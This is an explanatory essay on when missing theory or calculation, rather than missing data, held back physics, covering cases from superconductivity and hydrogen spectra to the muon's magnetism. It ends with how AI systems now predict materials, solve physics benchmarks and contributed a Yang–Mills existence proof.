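For the first 15 years after superconductivity was discovered, nobody had the law needed to explain it. Einstein suggested in 1922 that the current runs along closed chains of molecules, which implied that it could not pass from one superconductor into another. Kamerlingh Onnes joined lead to tin and found that the current did pass between them, and Einstein reported this contrary result in a postscript to his paper. *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919-1922* points out that Einstein was working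 long before physicists had the concept of a quantum wave function.

Within a few years of 1926, Felix Bloch and others had used quantum mechanics to explain ordinary conduction, but the same methods failed for superconductivity. Bloch and Lev Landau each supposed that a cold metal carries a current in its lowest-energy state. Bloch then proved that this is impossible. Suppose N electrons of mass m have a total momentum P, and each receives a small extra momentum q. The forces between particles depend only on their positions, so the energy changes by

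q·P/m + Nq²/2m

If P is not zero, a small enough q in the opposite direction makes this negative, so the original state did not have the lowest energy. Mathematics thus ruled out two theories without any new measurement. Bloch's criticism also led Niels Bohr to withdraw a 1932 paper, already in proof, that described a rigid lattice of electrons moving as a whole. Theorists at the time often quoted Bloch's joke that one could disprove any theory of superconductivity.

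Most of these theorists were trying to explain a perfect conductor, which would keep whatever magnetic field it contained when it cooled. In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld discovered that a superconductor expels the field instead. The brothers Fritz and Heinz London soon found an equation for this. In a perfect conductor, the rate of change of the current depends on the rate of change of the field, so a steady field remains inside. The Londons dropped both rates and related the current to the field itself, which makes the field die away just below the surface. Their equation described the effect correctly but did not explain what the electrons were doing.

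Landau had partly anticipated Meissner and Ochsenfeld's result. He argued, almost certainly before hearing of their experiment, that electrons scatter constantly just above the critical temperature and are very unlikely to all stop scattering just below it. Werner Heisenberg knew the result when he published a theory of superconductivity in 1947, but he still treated perfect conduction as the basic fact. A year later Fritz London showed that Heisenberg's theory could not produce a superconductor.

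In 1950 two American groups found that heavier isotopes of mercury become superconducting at slightly lower temperatures. Raising the average atomic mass from 199.5 to 203.4 lowers the critical temperature from 4.185 to 4.146 kelvin. Extra neutrons hardly affect the electrons but make the atoms vibrate more slowly, so the vibrations had to play a part in superconductivity. Herbert Fröhlich had predicted this effect from theory. He and John Bardeen worked out that a passing electron pulls the surrounding positive ions slightly together, and their concentrated charge attracts a second electron.

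By 1956 Richard Feynman thought that this model was right and that somebody only had to solve it. He tried to do so by adding a series of corrections to an ordinary metal, but never obtained a superconductor. Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer succeeded in 1957 with what physicists call BCS theory, in which electrons form pairs. The critical temperature is roughly

T_c ≈ 1.13 × T_v × e^(−1/λ)

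where T_v is the typical energy of the vibrations, expressed as a temperature, and λ is the strength of the attraction. Anyone who expands e^(−1/λ) in powers of λ finds that every term is zero. Feynman could have calculated a million corrections without finding superconductivity.

Better mathematics would probably have saved most of the seven years before BCS theory appeared in 1957, because theorists had the right model by 1950. Before 1926, even a perfect mathematician would have lacked the Schrödinger equation. The years from 1926 to 1950 are harder to judge. Landau's argument and Fröhlich's prediction suggest that a strong enough theorist could have gone from the Schrödinger equation to BCS theory without the experiments of 1933 and 1950. But some of the best physicists alive proposed a series of plausible mechanisms, and experiments eliminated several. Nazi rule and the war also drew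 many researchers away from the problem. And all of these theorists already knew from Kamerlingh Onnes's measurement that superconductivity existed. Without it, they would have had little reason to look for an effect that the standard approximation misses completely.

### The cuprates

BCS theory explained the known superconductors but did little to help find new ones. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh K. P. and colleagues, 2025) lists six discoveries that it calls accidental. One is magnesium diboride, an ordinary BCS superconductor that chemists had known since the 1950s but nobody tested for superconductivity until 2001. The list is slightly unfair to theorists, who had proposed nickel-based superconductors in 1999, twenty years before experimenters made one. Prediction is difficult partly because, in the BCS formula,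 a small error in the attraction λ produces a large error in the critical temperature. If T_v is 300 kelvin, raising λ from 0.25 to 0.30 doubles the critical temperature from 6 to 12 kelvin.

The most important discovery on the list came in 1986, when Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM in Zurich found superconductivity at around 30 kelvin in a copper oxide. Within a year, other researchers had reached 93 kelvin with a related compound. Bednorz and Müller were deliberately searching among oxides, but few physicists now accept the theoretical idea that guided them.

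Physicists have since measured these materials, called cuprates, in great detail. They agree that the electrons form pairs with a different symmetry from those in ordinary superconductors, but not on what holds the pairs together.

Much of the argument concerns the pseudogap, a partial loss of available electron states that begins above the critical temperature. It could consist of electron pairs that have formed but do not yet move together, or it could be a kind of order that competes with superconductivity. Experiments in October 2026 favoured the second explanation. *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (McRae, 2026) describes evidence that two quantum states compete in cuprates and that the pseudogap may not foster superconductivity. *Quantum Tug-of-War Limits Higher-Temperature Superconductivity* (Simons Foundation, 2026) also attributes the difficulty of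 reaching higher temperatures to a competing state.

Evidence for pairs followed in November. In *Equivalence of pseudogap and pairing energy in a cuprate high-temperature superconductor*, Niu, Ortego Larrazabal and colleagues (2026) measured tiny fluctuations in the current between a microscope's tip and a cuprate, which reveal how much charge crosses at a time. They found that pairing sets in at the pseudogap energy. Both results could be right if the pseudogap has more than one cause, but no agreed theory has emerged in 2026.

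Simpler facts also lack an explanation. In one family of cuprates, the critical temperature rises as the number of neighbouring copper-oxide layers increases from one to three. *A layer-number perspective on high-temperature superconductivity in the BSCCO family* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) lists several possible causes, all of which change together when a layer is added. It concludes that existing measurements cannot separate them.

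Experimenters are trying to help by making simpler samples. In August 2026 Science and Technology Daily reported that a team led from Fudan University had isolated a cuprate with a single copper-oxide plane. Its critical temperature was only about 10 per cent lower than in a thick crystal, which is strong evidence that one plane is enough for superconductivity. In December another Chinese team reported superconductivity in the structurally simplest cuprate, both with electrons added and with electrons removed, according to Cailian Press' *我国科学家在高温超导领域取得重要突破* (2026). This approach fits Laughlin and Pines's view that breakthroughs usually come from cases where competing effects are absent. They wondered whether anyone would have discovered quantum mechanics without the hydrogen atom.

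Theorists have also simplified the problem. In the Hubbard model, electrons hop between neighbouring points on a square grid, and two electrons at the same point raise the energy. Each point can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold one of each, so an 8 × 8 grid has 4⁶⁴ states, or about 3 × 10³⁸. In 2020 the best calculations showed no superconductivity in the simplest version of the model at parameter values relevant to cuprates. In 2024 a team found superconductivity after also allowing diagonal hops. The competing states differ in energy by only about a hundredth of the energy associated with a hop, so a slightly inaccurate method can give the wrong one.

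The cuprates are therefore a strong counterexample to the idea that progress in physics is always limited by missing data. A superintelligence that could reliably solve the Hubbard model could determine whether the model explains the measurements physicists already have.

### The quantum Hall effects

In 1980 the German physicist Klaus von Klitzing studied electrons in a thin layer inside a silicon transistor, at low temperature and in a strong magnetic field. He divided the voltage across the layer by the current along it. As he changed the number of electrons, this resistance stayed constant over certain ranges, at values of

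h/(νe²) ≈ 25,812.8 ohms / ν

where h is Planck's constant, e is the electron's charge and ν is a whole number. Theorists in Japan had calculated in 1975 that the resistance should take roughly these values under certain conditions, but nobody expected them to be exact in an imperfect sample.

Laughlin and Pines say that physicists cannot deduce this effect from the basic equation, because an approximate calculation can't predict an exact result. But in 1981 Laughlin had explained the exactness using gauge invariance, a symmetry of the Schrödinger equation. A symmetry can give an exact answer without anyone solving the equation for every electron, as charge conservation did in Weinberg's argument. A theorist could have made this deduction before 1980, but would first have had to suspect that there was an exact result to find.

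Two years later, Daniel Tsui, Horst Störmer and Arthur Gossard were looking for a crystal of electrons and instead found a step at ν = 1/3, which Laughlin's argument for whole numbers did not explain. In 1983 he solved this problem as well, by guessing a formula for the state of all the electrons at once. If a complex number zᵢ gives the position of electron i, the main part of the formula is the product, over every pair of electrons, of

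(zᵢ − zⱼ)³

Laughlin guessed a formula whose value becomes very small when any two electrons are close, so it describes electrons that stay well apart. For a few electrons, he could compare the guess with a direct solution of the equation, and they matched to better than 99 per cent. The formula also implied that the layer contains particle-like disturbances with a third of an electron's charge, which experimenters detected in 1997. Laughlin needed the surprising measurement to know what to guess, but he then worked out far more than the experimenters had measured.

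### Cases where theorists led

Explaining the quantum Hall effect let theorists predict a new kind of material. They realised that ν counts something like the twists in a closed belt, which cannot change gradually. In 2005 Charles Kane and Eugene Mele showed that a related kind of twist could exist without a magnetic field in a material, called a topological insulator, that insulates in its interior but conducts along its edges. Their first candidate was graphene (a single layer of carbon atoms), but the effect there turned out to be far too weak. In 2006 Andrei Bernevig, Taylor Hughes and Shoucheng Zhang calculated that a layer of mercury telluride would work if it was more than about 6.3 nanometres thick. A group in Würzburg measured the predicted edge conduction in 2007 and found that thinner layers did not have it.

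In 2019 theorists checked about 27,000 known materials and calculated that more than a quarter were topological in some way. Physicists had handled such materials for decades without noticing this, which supports Yudkowsky's view that physicists overlook what is in front of them.

Theorists also led the search for hydrogen-rich superconductors. Light atoms vibrate quickly, which raises the superconducting temperature in the BCS formula, so Neil Ashcroft proposed metallic hydrogen as a superconductor in 1968 and hydrogen compounds in 2004. In 2017 two groups calculated that the lanthanum compound LaH₁₀ would superconduct at 274 to 288 kelvin under about two million atmospheres. By 2019 two laboratories had found superconductivity in it at 250 to 260 kelvin, under slightly lower pressures. Albu Mustaf and colleagues count the hydrides as a rare success for prediction.

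Both predictions were about materials for which the standard approximations work. In mercury telluride, theorists can treat the electrons as almost independent, and in LaH₁₀ the attraction between electrons comes from vibrations that they know how to calculate. Both predictions also built on earlier unexpected experimental results.

Theory predicted only part of the behavior of twisted graphene. If one sheet of graphene lies on another at a slight angle, the two grids of atoms form a larger repeating pattern. In 2011 Rafi Bistritzer and Allan MacDonald calculated that at about 1.1 degrees, where each repeat contains roughly 11,000 atoms, some of the electrons would almost stop moving, and the repulsion between them would then dominate. Pablo Jarillo-Herrero's group at MIT made such samples and in 2018 found that they became insulating or, with a slightly different number of electrons, superconducting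 below 1.7 kelvin. The 2011 calculation, which treated electrons one at a time, gave the correct angle but did not predict superconductivity, and physicists still disagree about its cause.

### Materials predicted by AI

AI systems can now make predictions of this kind in huge numbers. Most learn from the results of density functional calculations and then estimate the properties of new crystals far faster than those calculations can. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, and released the 380,000 that researchers were most likely to be able to make. Berkeley Lab (2023) quoted the project's leader as saying that other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. That is about one in 3,000 of the 2.2 million, though nobody had tried to make most of the others.

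Making a predicted compound, and recognising it afterwards, can be harder than predicting it. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new compounds. Critics argued that about two-thirds were probably known already. Responding to such concerns in a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that a new analysis confirmed 36 of 40 successes, but "new" now means new to the prediction system and not necessarily to science.

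Superconductors are a harder test, because the crystal must also have the right electrons and vibrations. Li, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, built an AI agent that screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of processor time and picked out 68,000 likely superconductors. They made seven materials it had predicted would superconduct, and six did, at temperatures up to 6.5 kelvin. The seventh failed, probably because its vanadium atoms are magnetic and the training calculations left out magnetism. All seven contain rhenium and resemble known superconductors, so this high success rate may not apply to the other candidates.

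Predicted critical temperatures are less reliable. Albu Mustaf and colleagues made two compounds identified in a search that used machine learning and more detailed calculations. Both were superconductors, but one had a critical temperature of 0.81 kelvin instead of the predicted 3.37, and the other 0.95 instead of 1.88. The search had at first passed over the second compound because calculations suggested that it might be unstable.

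Prakash, Gibson and colleagues used AI to generate crystals and found 773 with a calculated critical temperature above 5 kelvin, but their laboratory tests showed that unfamiliar compounds are difficult to make (*Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*, 2025). Inácio examined 1,248 crystals generated by Microsoft's MatterGen and found none that was both new and stable and had a structure associated with electron pairing (*Generating is not discovering*, 2026). Inácio worked alone and calibrated the method on only six known superconductors, so it may have missed some good candidates.

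Language models have a similar difficulty with synthesis. Earlier in 2026, the company Discovered Materials tested seven models on its *Material Discovery Bench*. All seven found new materials by calculation, but the company judged that only one of those materials had a plausible synthesis route.

Chemists can often solve such problems by trial and error. A deeper limitation is that, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the standard calculations they trained on are inadequate for cuprates and iron-based superconductors. Without better calculations or more measurements to learn from, their agent could screen a billion more crystals and still miss another surprise like the cuprates.

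## Where theory or calculation has been the bottleneck

Physicists have sometimes had measurements but lacked the idea or calculation needed to use them, as with superconductivity, which took 46 years to explain. Such cases are the best historical evidence that more mathematical power would speed up physics. But a long delay alone does not prove this, because experimenters may have supplied something essential in the meantime.

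### Balmer's formula for hydrogen

Hydrogen gas glows when an electric current passes through it, but only at a few sharp wavelengths. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a mathematics teacher at a girls' school in Basel, found one formula for all four of the wavelengths then known in visible light:

λ = 364.56 × n²/(n² − 4) nanometres

With n equal to 3, 4, 5 and 6, this gives 656.2, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.1 nanometres, which match the best measurements of the time to about one part in 40,000. Balmer then learned that astronomers had measured more hydrogen lines in ultraviolet light from stars, and his formula fitted those too. The formula has only one adjustable number, so three of the four visible lines each provided about 15 bits of evidence for it, compared with fewer than seven bits in total for Eddington's 137. The figure for Balmer doesn't allow for the formulas he tried and rejected.

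Balmer had found a correct rule from very little data, but he could not explain it. Niels Bohr did so in 1913, by proposing that the electron in a hydrogen atom can circle the nucleus only in certain numbered orbits and gives off light when it drops from one to another. The visible lines come from drops to the second orbit, which is why the formula contains a 4. Bohr could also calculate the constant that sets the frequencies:

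2π²me⁴/h³

Here m and e are the electron's mass and charge, and h is Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. He got 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, and the measured value was 3.29 × 10¹⁵. The uncertainty in m, e and h could account for the difference.

Nobody knew any of these three quantities in 1885. J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897, and Max Planck introduced h in 1900 to explain the measured radiation from hot objects. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford inferred that atoms have a nucleus, because a few of the particles his colleagues fired at gold foil bounced back. Bohr started from Rutherford's atom. He seems to have paid no attention to Balmer's formula until a colleague mentioned it early in 1913, and he published his explanation within months.

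A stronger theorist might have partly explained Balmer's formula before Bohr did. In 1888 Johannes Rydberg rewrote the formula as a difference between two terms. After Einstein proposed light quanta in 1905, someone could have interpreted each term as an energy of the atom, but nobody did for eight years. For most of the 28 years between Balmer and Bohr, though, theorists lacked the necessary evidence from other experiments.

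Bohr's idea then explained more of the data that astronomers already had. In the 1890s Edward Pickering had found unexplained lines in a star's spectrum, which astronomers thought came from hydrogen. Bohr attributed them to helium that had lost one of its two electrons, which should produce frequencies four times as high as hydrogen's. The British spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was not exactly 4. Bohr replied that the nucleus also moves slightly, which makes the ratio 4.00163, in agreement with Fowler's measurements.

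### A temperature of 2.3 kelvin

In 1941 the Canadian astronomer Andrew McKellar worked out the temperature of some molecules in the gas between the stars. The molecules were cyanogen, made of one carbon and one nitrogen atom, and they absorb particular wavelengths of starlight. A rotating molecule absorbs slightly different wavelengths from one that is not rotating, so the strengths of the lines reveal how many are in each state. At a temperature of T kelvin, the number in the slowest rotating state divided by the number not rotating should be

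3 × e^(−5.45/T)

Measurements from the Mount Wilson observatory in California implied a ratio of a little under 0.3, which gives a temperature of about 2.3 kelvin.

A cyanogen molecule left alone in space stops rotating within about a day, so something had to be making the molecules rotate again. Faint radiation throughout space would do this. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman, who worked with the physicist George Gamow, calculated that a hot early universe should have left behind radiation with a temperature of about 5 kelvin, so the cyanogen measurement and its explanation had now both been published.

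Nobody correctly connected McKellar's figure of 2.3 kelvin with Gamow's theory. Gerhard Herzberg included the figure in a standard textbook in 1950, but wrote that it had "of course only a very restricted meaning". Fred Hoyle came closest the same year. He compared the figure with Gamow's theory, but he thought the theory required a much higher temperature and took the difference as evidence against it.

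In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, at Bell Labs, reported radio noise from every direction with a temperature of about 3.5 kelvin. Physicists at Princeton recognised it as radiation from the early universe. Its temperature is now known to be 2.725 kelvin. Within about a year, several astronomers realised that McKellar's molecules had been responding to the same radiation.

The new evidence from Bell Labs mattered because it came from a different wavelength. Cyanogen responds to radiation at 2.6 millimetres, and collisions with other particles might have explained a single reading there. Penzias and Wilson measured at 7.35 centimetres, and two similar temperatures at such different wavelengths were much harder to explain another way. But an astronomer who took McKellar's measurement and Alpher and Herman's prediction seriously could have checked whether cyanogen had the same temperature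 in other clouds and asked radio astronomers to look for the noise.

The delay after 1948 was therefore mainly due to a missed connection, and making it required no difficult mathematics. A mind that had read all of physics and astronomy would have a good chance of making such connections. It would also need good judgement, because the literature contains many odd measurements that were mistakes.

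### Colliding black holes

Physicists have had Einstein's equations since 1915, but they have no exact formula for how two black holes spiral together. While the holes are far apart, theorists can start from Newton's theory and add corrections. This method fails in the last few orbits, when the holes move at around half the speed of light, so physicists have to solve the full equations on a computer.

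Susan Hahn and Richard Lindquist first tried to simulate two black holes on a computer in 1964. For the next four decades, programs usually crashed before the black holes had completed one orbit. Six of Einstein's ten equations describe how the geometry of space changes over time, and the other four are constraints it must satisfy at every moment. An exact solution that satisfies the constraints at the start continues to satisfy them. But a computer rounds numbers, and in many versions of the equations the resulting errors grow exponentially.

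In 2005 Frans Pretorius completed the first simulation of two black holes that ran through an orbit, the merger and the settling of the final black hole. He wrote the equations in different coordinates and added terms that are zero for an exact solution but shrink violations of the constraints. He also left out a region inside each hole, since nothing there can affect the outside. Within months, two other American groups succeeded with a simpler method. The decisive improvement was in the mathematics, though faster computers also helped.

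LIGO detected its first gravitational waves on 14 September 2015. A program that looked for any burst appearing in both detectors found the signal first, so physicists could have detected it without Pretorius's work. But they needed simulations to find out what had caused it. By comparing the signal with calculated ones, they concluded that black holes of about 36 and 29 times the Sun's mass had merged into one of 62. The missing three solar masses had left as gravitational waves. The comparison also tested general relativity in much stronger gravity than the Sun's.

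Theorists had the calculation ready ten years before the data, so it did not delay this discovery. If the calculation had taken until 2025, astronomers would have collected more than 200 signals that they could not fully interpret. Calculation could still become a bottleneck for the next generation of detectors. Michael Pürrer and Carl-Johan Haster estimated in 2020 that simulations would have to become about ten times as accurate for these detectors, and the faster approximate models based on them about a thousand times as accurate.

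### The muon's magnetism

Calculation is already the limit in one of the most precise tests of the Standard Model. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet, whose strength physicists describe with a number called g. Dirac's equation gives exactly 2, but the true value is slightly higher because the muon constantly emits and reabsorbs other particles. Physicists quote the excess as

a = (g − 2)/2

The largest contribution to the muon's anomalous magnetic moment, from a single photon, is about 0.00116. Every other kind of particle that interacts with the muon also contributes, including any that nobody has discovered. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most theories the muon is about 43,000 times as sensitive to heavy unknown particles as the electron is.

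Physicists at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, measured the muon's magnetic anomaly, a = (g − 2)/2, where g relates the muon's magnetism to its spin. They sent muons round a magnetic ring 14 metres across. If g were exactly 2, the direction of each muon's magnetism would turn in step with its path. Instead, it gained a full turn on the path about 229,000 times a second. They calculated a from this rate and the strength of the magnetic field.

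The table compares two predictions with the final measurement. The predictions come from Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues (2020), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, and from an update with the same main title by Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025). The measurement comes from Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*.

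| | a, in units of 10⁻¹¹ | Uncertainty | Distance from the experimental average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 | 5.8 sigma |
| Theory, 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 | 0.6 sigma |
| Fermilab's final result, 2025 | 116,592,070.5 | 14.8 | – |
| Average of experiments, 2025 | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 | – |

Before Fermilab's experiment, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York had measured a value about 3.5 sigma above the prediction. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021) reports Fermilab's first result, which was 3.3 sigma above the prediction by itself and 4.2 sigma above it when combined with Brookhaven's. Many physicists hoped the gap was a sign of new particles. If the 2020 prediction still stood, the gap would now be large enough to count as a discovery.

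The gap disappeared because theorists changed one part of the calculation, the effect of photons near the muon briefly turning into quarks. The strong force makes this effect very hard to calculate. It contributes only about 7,000 of the 116,592,033 units in the 2025 prediction, but it accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. Theorists have calculated the much larger part, which involves only photons and particles like the electron, to within 0.2 units. Its most difficult corrections required them to evaluate more than 12,000 diagrams.

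Physicists can find the contribution from quarks in two ways. They can infer it from experiments that measure how often colliding electrons and positrons produce particles made of quarks. They can also calculate it from the law of the strong force by dividing space and time into a grid, or lattice, and simulating the quarks on a supercomputer. Aoyama and colleagues relied on the collision data because lattice calculations were not yet precise enough.

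In 2021 a European group published the first lattice calculation with an uncertainty below 1 per cent. It gave a higher value than the collision data, and other groups later obtained similar results. Then physicists in Novosibirsk analysed 34 million collisions that had produced pairs of pions, and found a higher rate than earlier experiments had. A panel of experts questioned them about every part of the analysis and found no mistakes.

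Aliberti and colleagues concluded that the collision experiments disagreed too much for a meaningful average, so they used the lattice result instead. This change was the main reason the prediction rose by 223 units, more than five times the uncertainty theorists gave in 2020.

Here a calculation replaced experimental data in working out what a known law implies, though lattice theorists still have to set the quark masses and the strength of the strong force from measurements. The disagreement among the collision experiments remains unexplained. If the older experiments are right and the lattice calculations are wrong, the apparent sign of new physics will return.

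The experiment is now 4.3 times as precise as the theory. To match it, theorists would have to reduce the uncertainty in the lattice result from about 0.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If the errors were purely random and the methods stayed the same, this would take about 18 times as much computing. A better algorithm could do this with less, so greater mathematical ability would help here without any new measurement of the muon.

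### Theory errors in Higgs measurements

Physicists expect a similar problem with the Higgs boson. At the Large Hadron Collider, most Higgs bosons come from collisions between gluons, the carriers of the strong force. Experimenters can look for unknown particles by checking whether Higgs bosons appear at the rate the Standard Model predicts, but only if theorists can calculate that rate accurately.

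Physicists calculate how often proton collisions produce a Higgs boson by adding a series of corrections to a first approximation. The first approximation gives 16 picobarns, and the full calculation that Charalampos Anastasiou and colleagues published in 2016 gives 48.6. After three rounds of corrections for the strong force, the calculation still had an uncertainty of about 5 per cent. Another 3 per cent came from imperfect measurements of the strength of the strong force and of how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum, which mathematics alone cannot improve.

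A 2019 CERN study forecast that the upgraded Large Hadron Collider would measure the strength of most of the Higgs boson's main interactions with an uncertainty of 2 to 4 per cent. In its projections, theory is the largest source of error in most cases, even if theorists first halve their uncertainties. More collisions would bring little benefit in those cases without better calculations.

The imbalance could be greater at the proposed Future Circular Collider. It is planned to produce about six trillion Z bosons, compared with 17 million at an earlier CERN collider. The larger sample would reduce random errors by a factor of about 600, but theorists cannot yet calculate the Standard Model's predictions accurately enough to take full advantage of such data.

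### What AI has changed

AI agents are already very good at some of the work theorists do. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 TheoPhysEval problems at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. Astra still solved 46 without web access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the research literature.

Kagan-Kans reports that leading models had solved only about 60 per cent of the problems in preliminary tests that the project's organisers presented in September 2026. Astra at first appeared to have solved nearly 90 per cent. When the organisers showed it the experts' solutions and asked where its own had gone wrong, it replied that the mistakes were in theirs. The experts checked and agreed. Andreas Karch had written one of the faulty answers.

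Astra missed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. This resembles finding a law from data, whereas most of the other problems involved working out what a known theory implies. One failure is weak evidence of a general difficulty, particularly since the question involved some wordplay.

Two other tests give agents less guidance. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) turned 56 of physicists' own research projects into tasks. An agent receives roughly what a supervisor might tell a student at the start of a project, and has to choose the methods, get the right numbers and write a paper. Physicists who examined the failures blamed weak reasoning and a lack of expert intuition more than gaps in knowledge. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 82 questions that researchers had left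 open, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | Complete a calculation with a definite answer | 49 of 50 problems |
| FrontierPhysics | Carry out and write up a research project | 46 of 168 attempts |
| OpenProblemBench | Answer a question that experts have not answered | 14 per cent of 82 problems |

The results are not strictly comparable, because AI models judged the papers in FrontierPhysics and the solutions in OpenProblemBench. Four models judged the open problems, and each credited Astra with solving between 9 and 15 of them. Even nine solutions to questions that specialists had failed to answer would be impressive. All four models accepted Astra's proof about the accuracy of the chemist Linus Pauling's method for estimating the disorder in ice.

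Leading theorists now use AI in their work. According to Kagan-Kans, Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, and Juan Maldacena has acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers this year. Maldacena uses AI to search the literature and do calculations, and says many physicists find it helpful for some calculations that were previously "maybe too long".

Andrew Strominger, who helped count the internal states of black holes, was unimpressed by early versions of ChatGPT, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). He and several colleagues later used a more advanced version to study a type of gluon interaction that many physicists thought could not happen. The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* (2026) reports that they found it can happen for certain arrangements of the particles. An AI system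 proposed a compact formula for the interaction, which they tested against known consistency conditions. The arrangements require momenta that real particles cannot have, so this was a mathematical discovery about a known theory, not a prediction for a collider.

AI has probably contributed to the 30 per cent rise in high-energy theory papers in 2026, but the number of papers is a poor measure of progress. Chandra and colleagues say that agents asked to suggest new problems concentrate on details that a physicist might find uninteresting, and that agents are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting question when the original one proves too hard. These are impressions from their own work, not measurements, and the models are improving quickly. AI has greatly reduced the time and effort that calculation takes, but for now people still choose most of what to calculate.

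### The proof that Yang–Mills theory exists

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory in October 2026 is AI's most prominent result in mathematical physics, but it did not change any predictions. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the theory in 1954, and versions of it describe all three forces in the Standard Model. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that physicists use thoroughly tested approximations and simulations, but before the proof, nobody had defined the complete quantum theory by a set of axioms and proved that those axioms make sense. Mathematicians therefore did not know that the theory existed in that strict sense.

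David Gross and the four other physicists on the review committee withheld the proof while they checked it, which frustrated mathematicians. According to the French news article *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026), the committee announced on 9 November that it was putting the proof online.

A computer had already checked the logic, so the committee concentrated on whether OpenAI had proved the right theorem. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on. On 25 November the committee released the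 rest of OpenAI's material without having assessed it.

The proof changed no prediction because physicists already knew how to calculate with the theory. They had used lattice simulations for decades, and by 2008 they could calculate the proton's mass to within a few per cent. The proof covers only a version of the theory without quarks and does not make the simulations faster or more accurate, so it does not reduce the uncertainty that the force described by the theory causes in the muon's predicted magnetism.

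Mathematicians still have not proved that the lightest particle in this version has a mass above zero, a property they call the mass gap. Here, too, physicists already have an answer from simulations, about 1.7 GeV. The methods in OpenAI's proof may still be useful for theories that physicists understand less well.

### Where mathematical power helps most

Better mathematics has helped physicists most when they already had the law and needed to work out its consequences, as with black holes and the muon, or had data that they had not connected with a theory. Even in these cases, much of the delay may have been unavoidable. A better theorist could have saved perhaps eight of the 28 years between Balmer's formula and Bohr's explanation, and about three of the 56 between the discovery of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and general relativity. For McKellar's temperature, the saving could have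 been up to 17 of 24 years.

Historians can identify neglected data only after somebody has explained them, so nobody knows how many similar cases remain. A powerful AI could search old measurements for such cases with little effort. It could also start now on calculations that physicists know they need, such as the contribution of quarks to the muon's magnetism and more accurate predictions of the signals from merging black holes.
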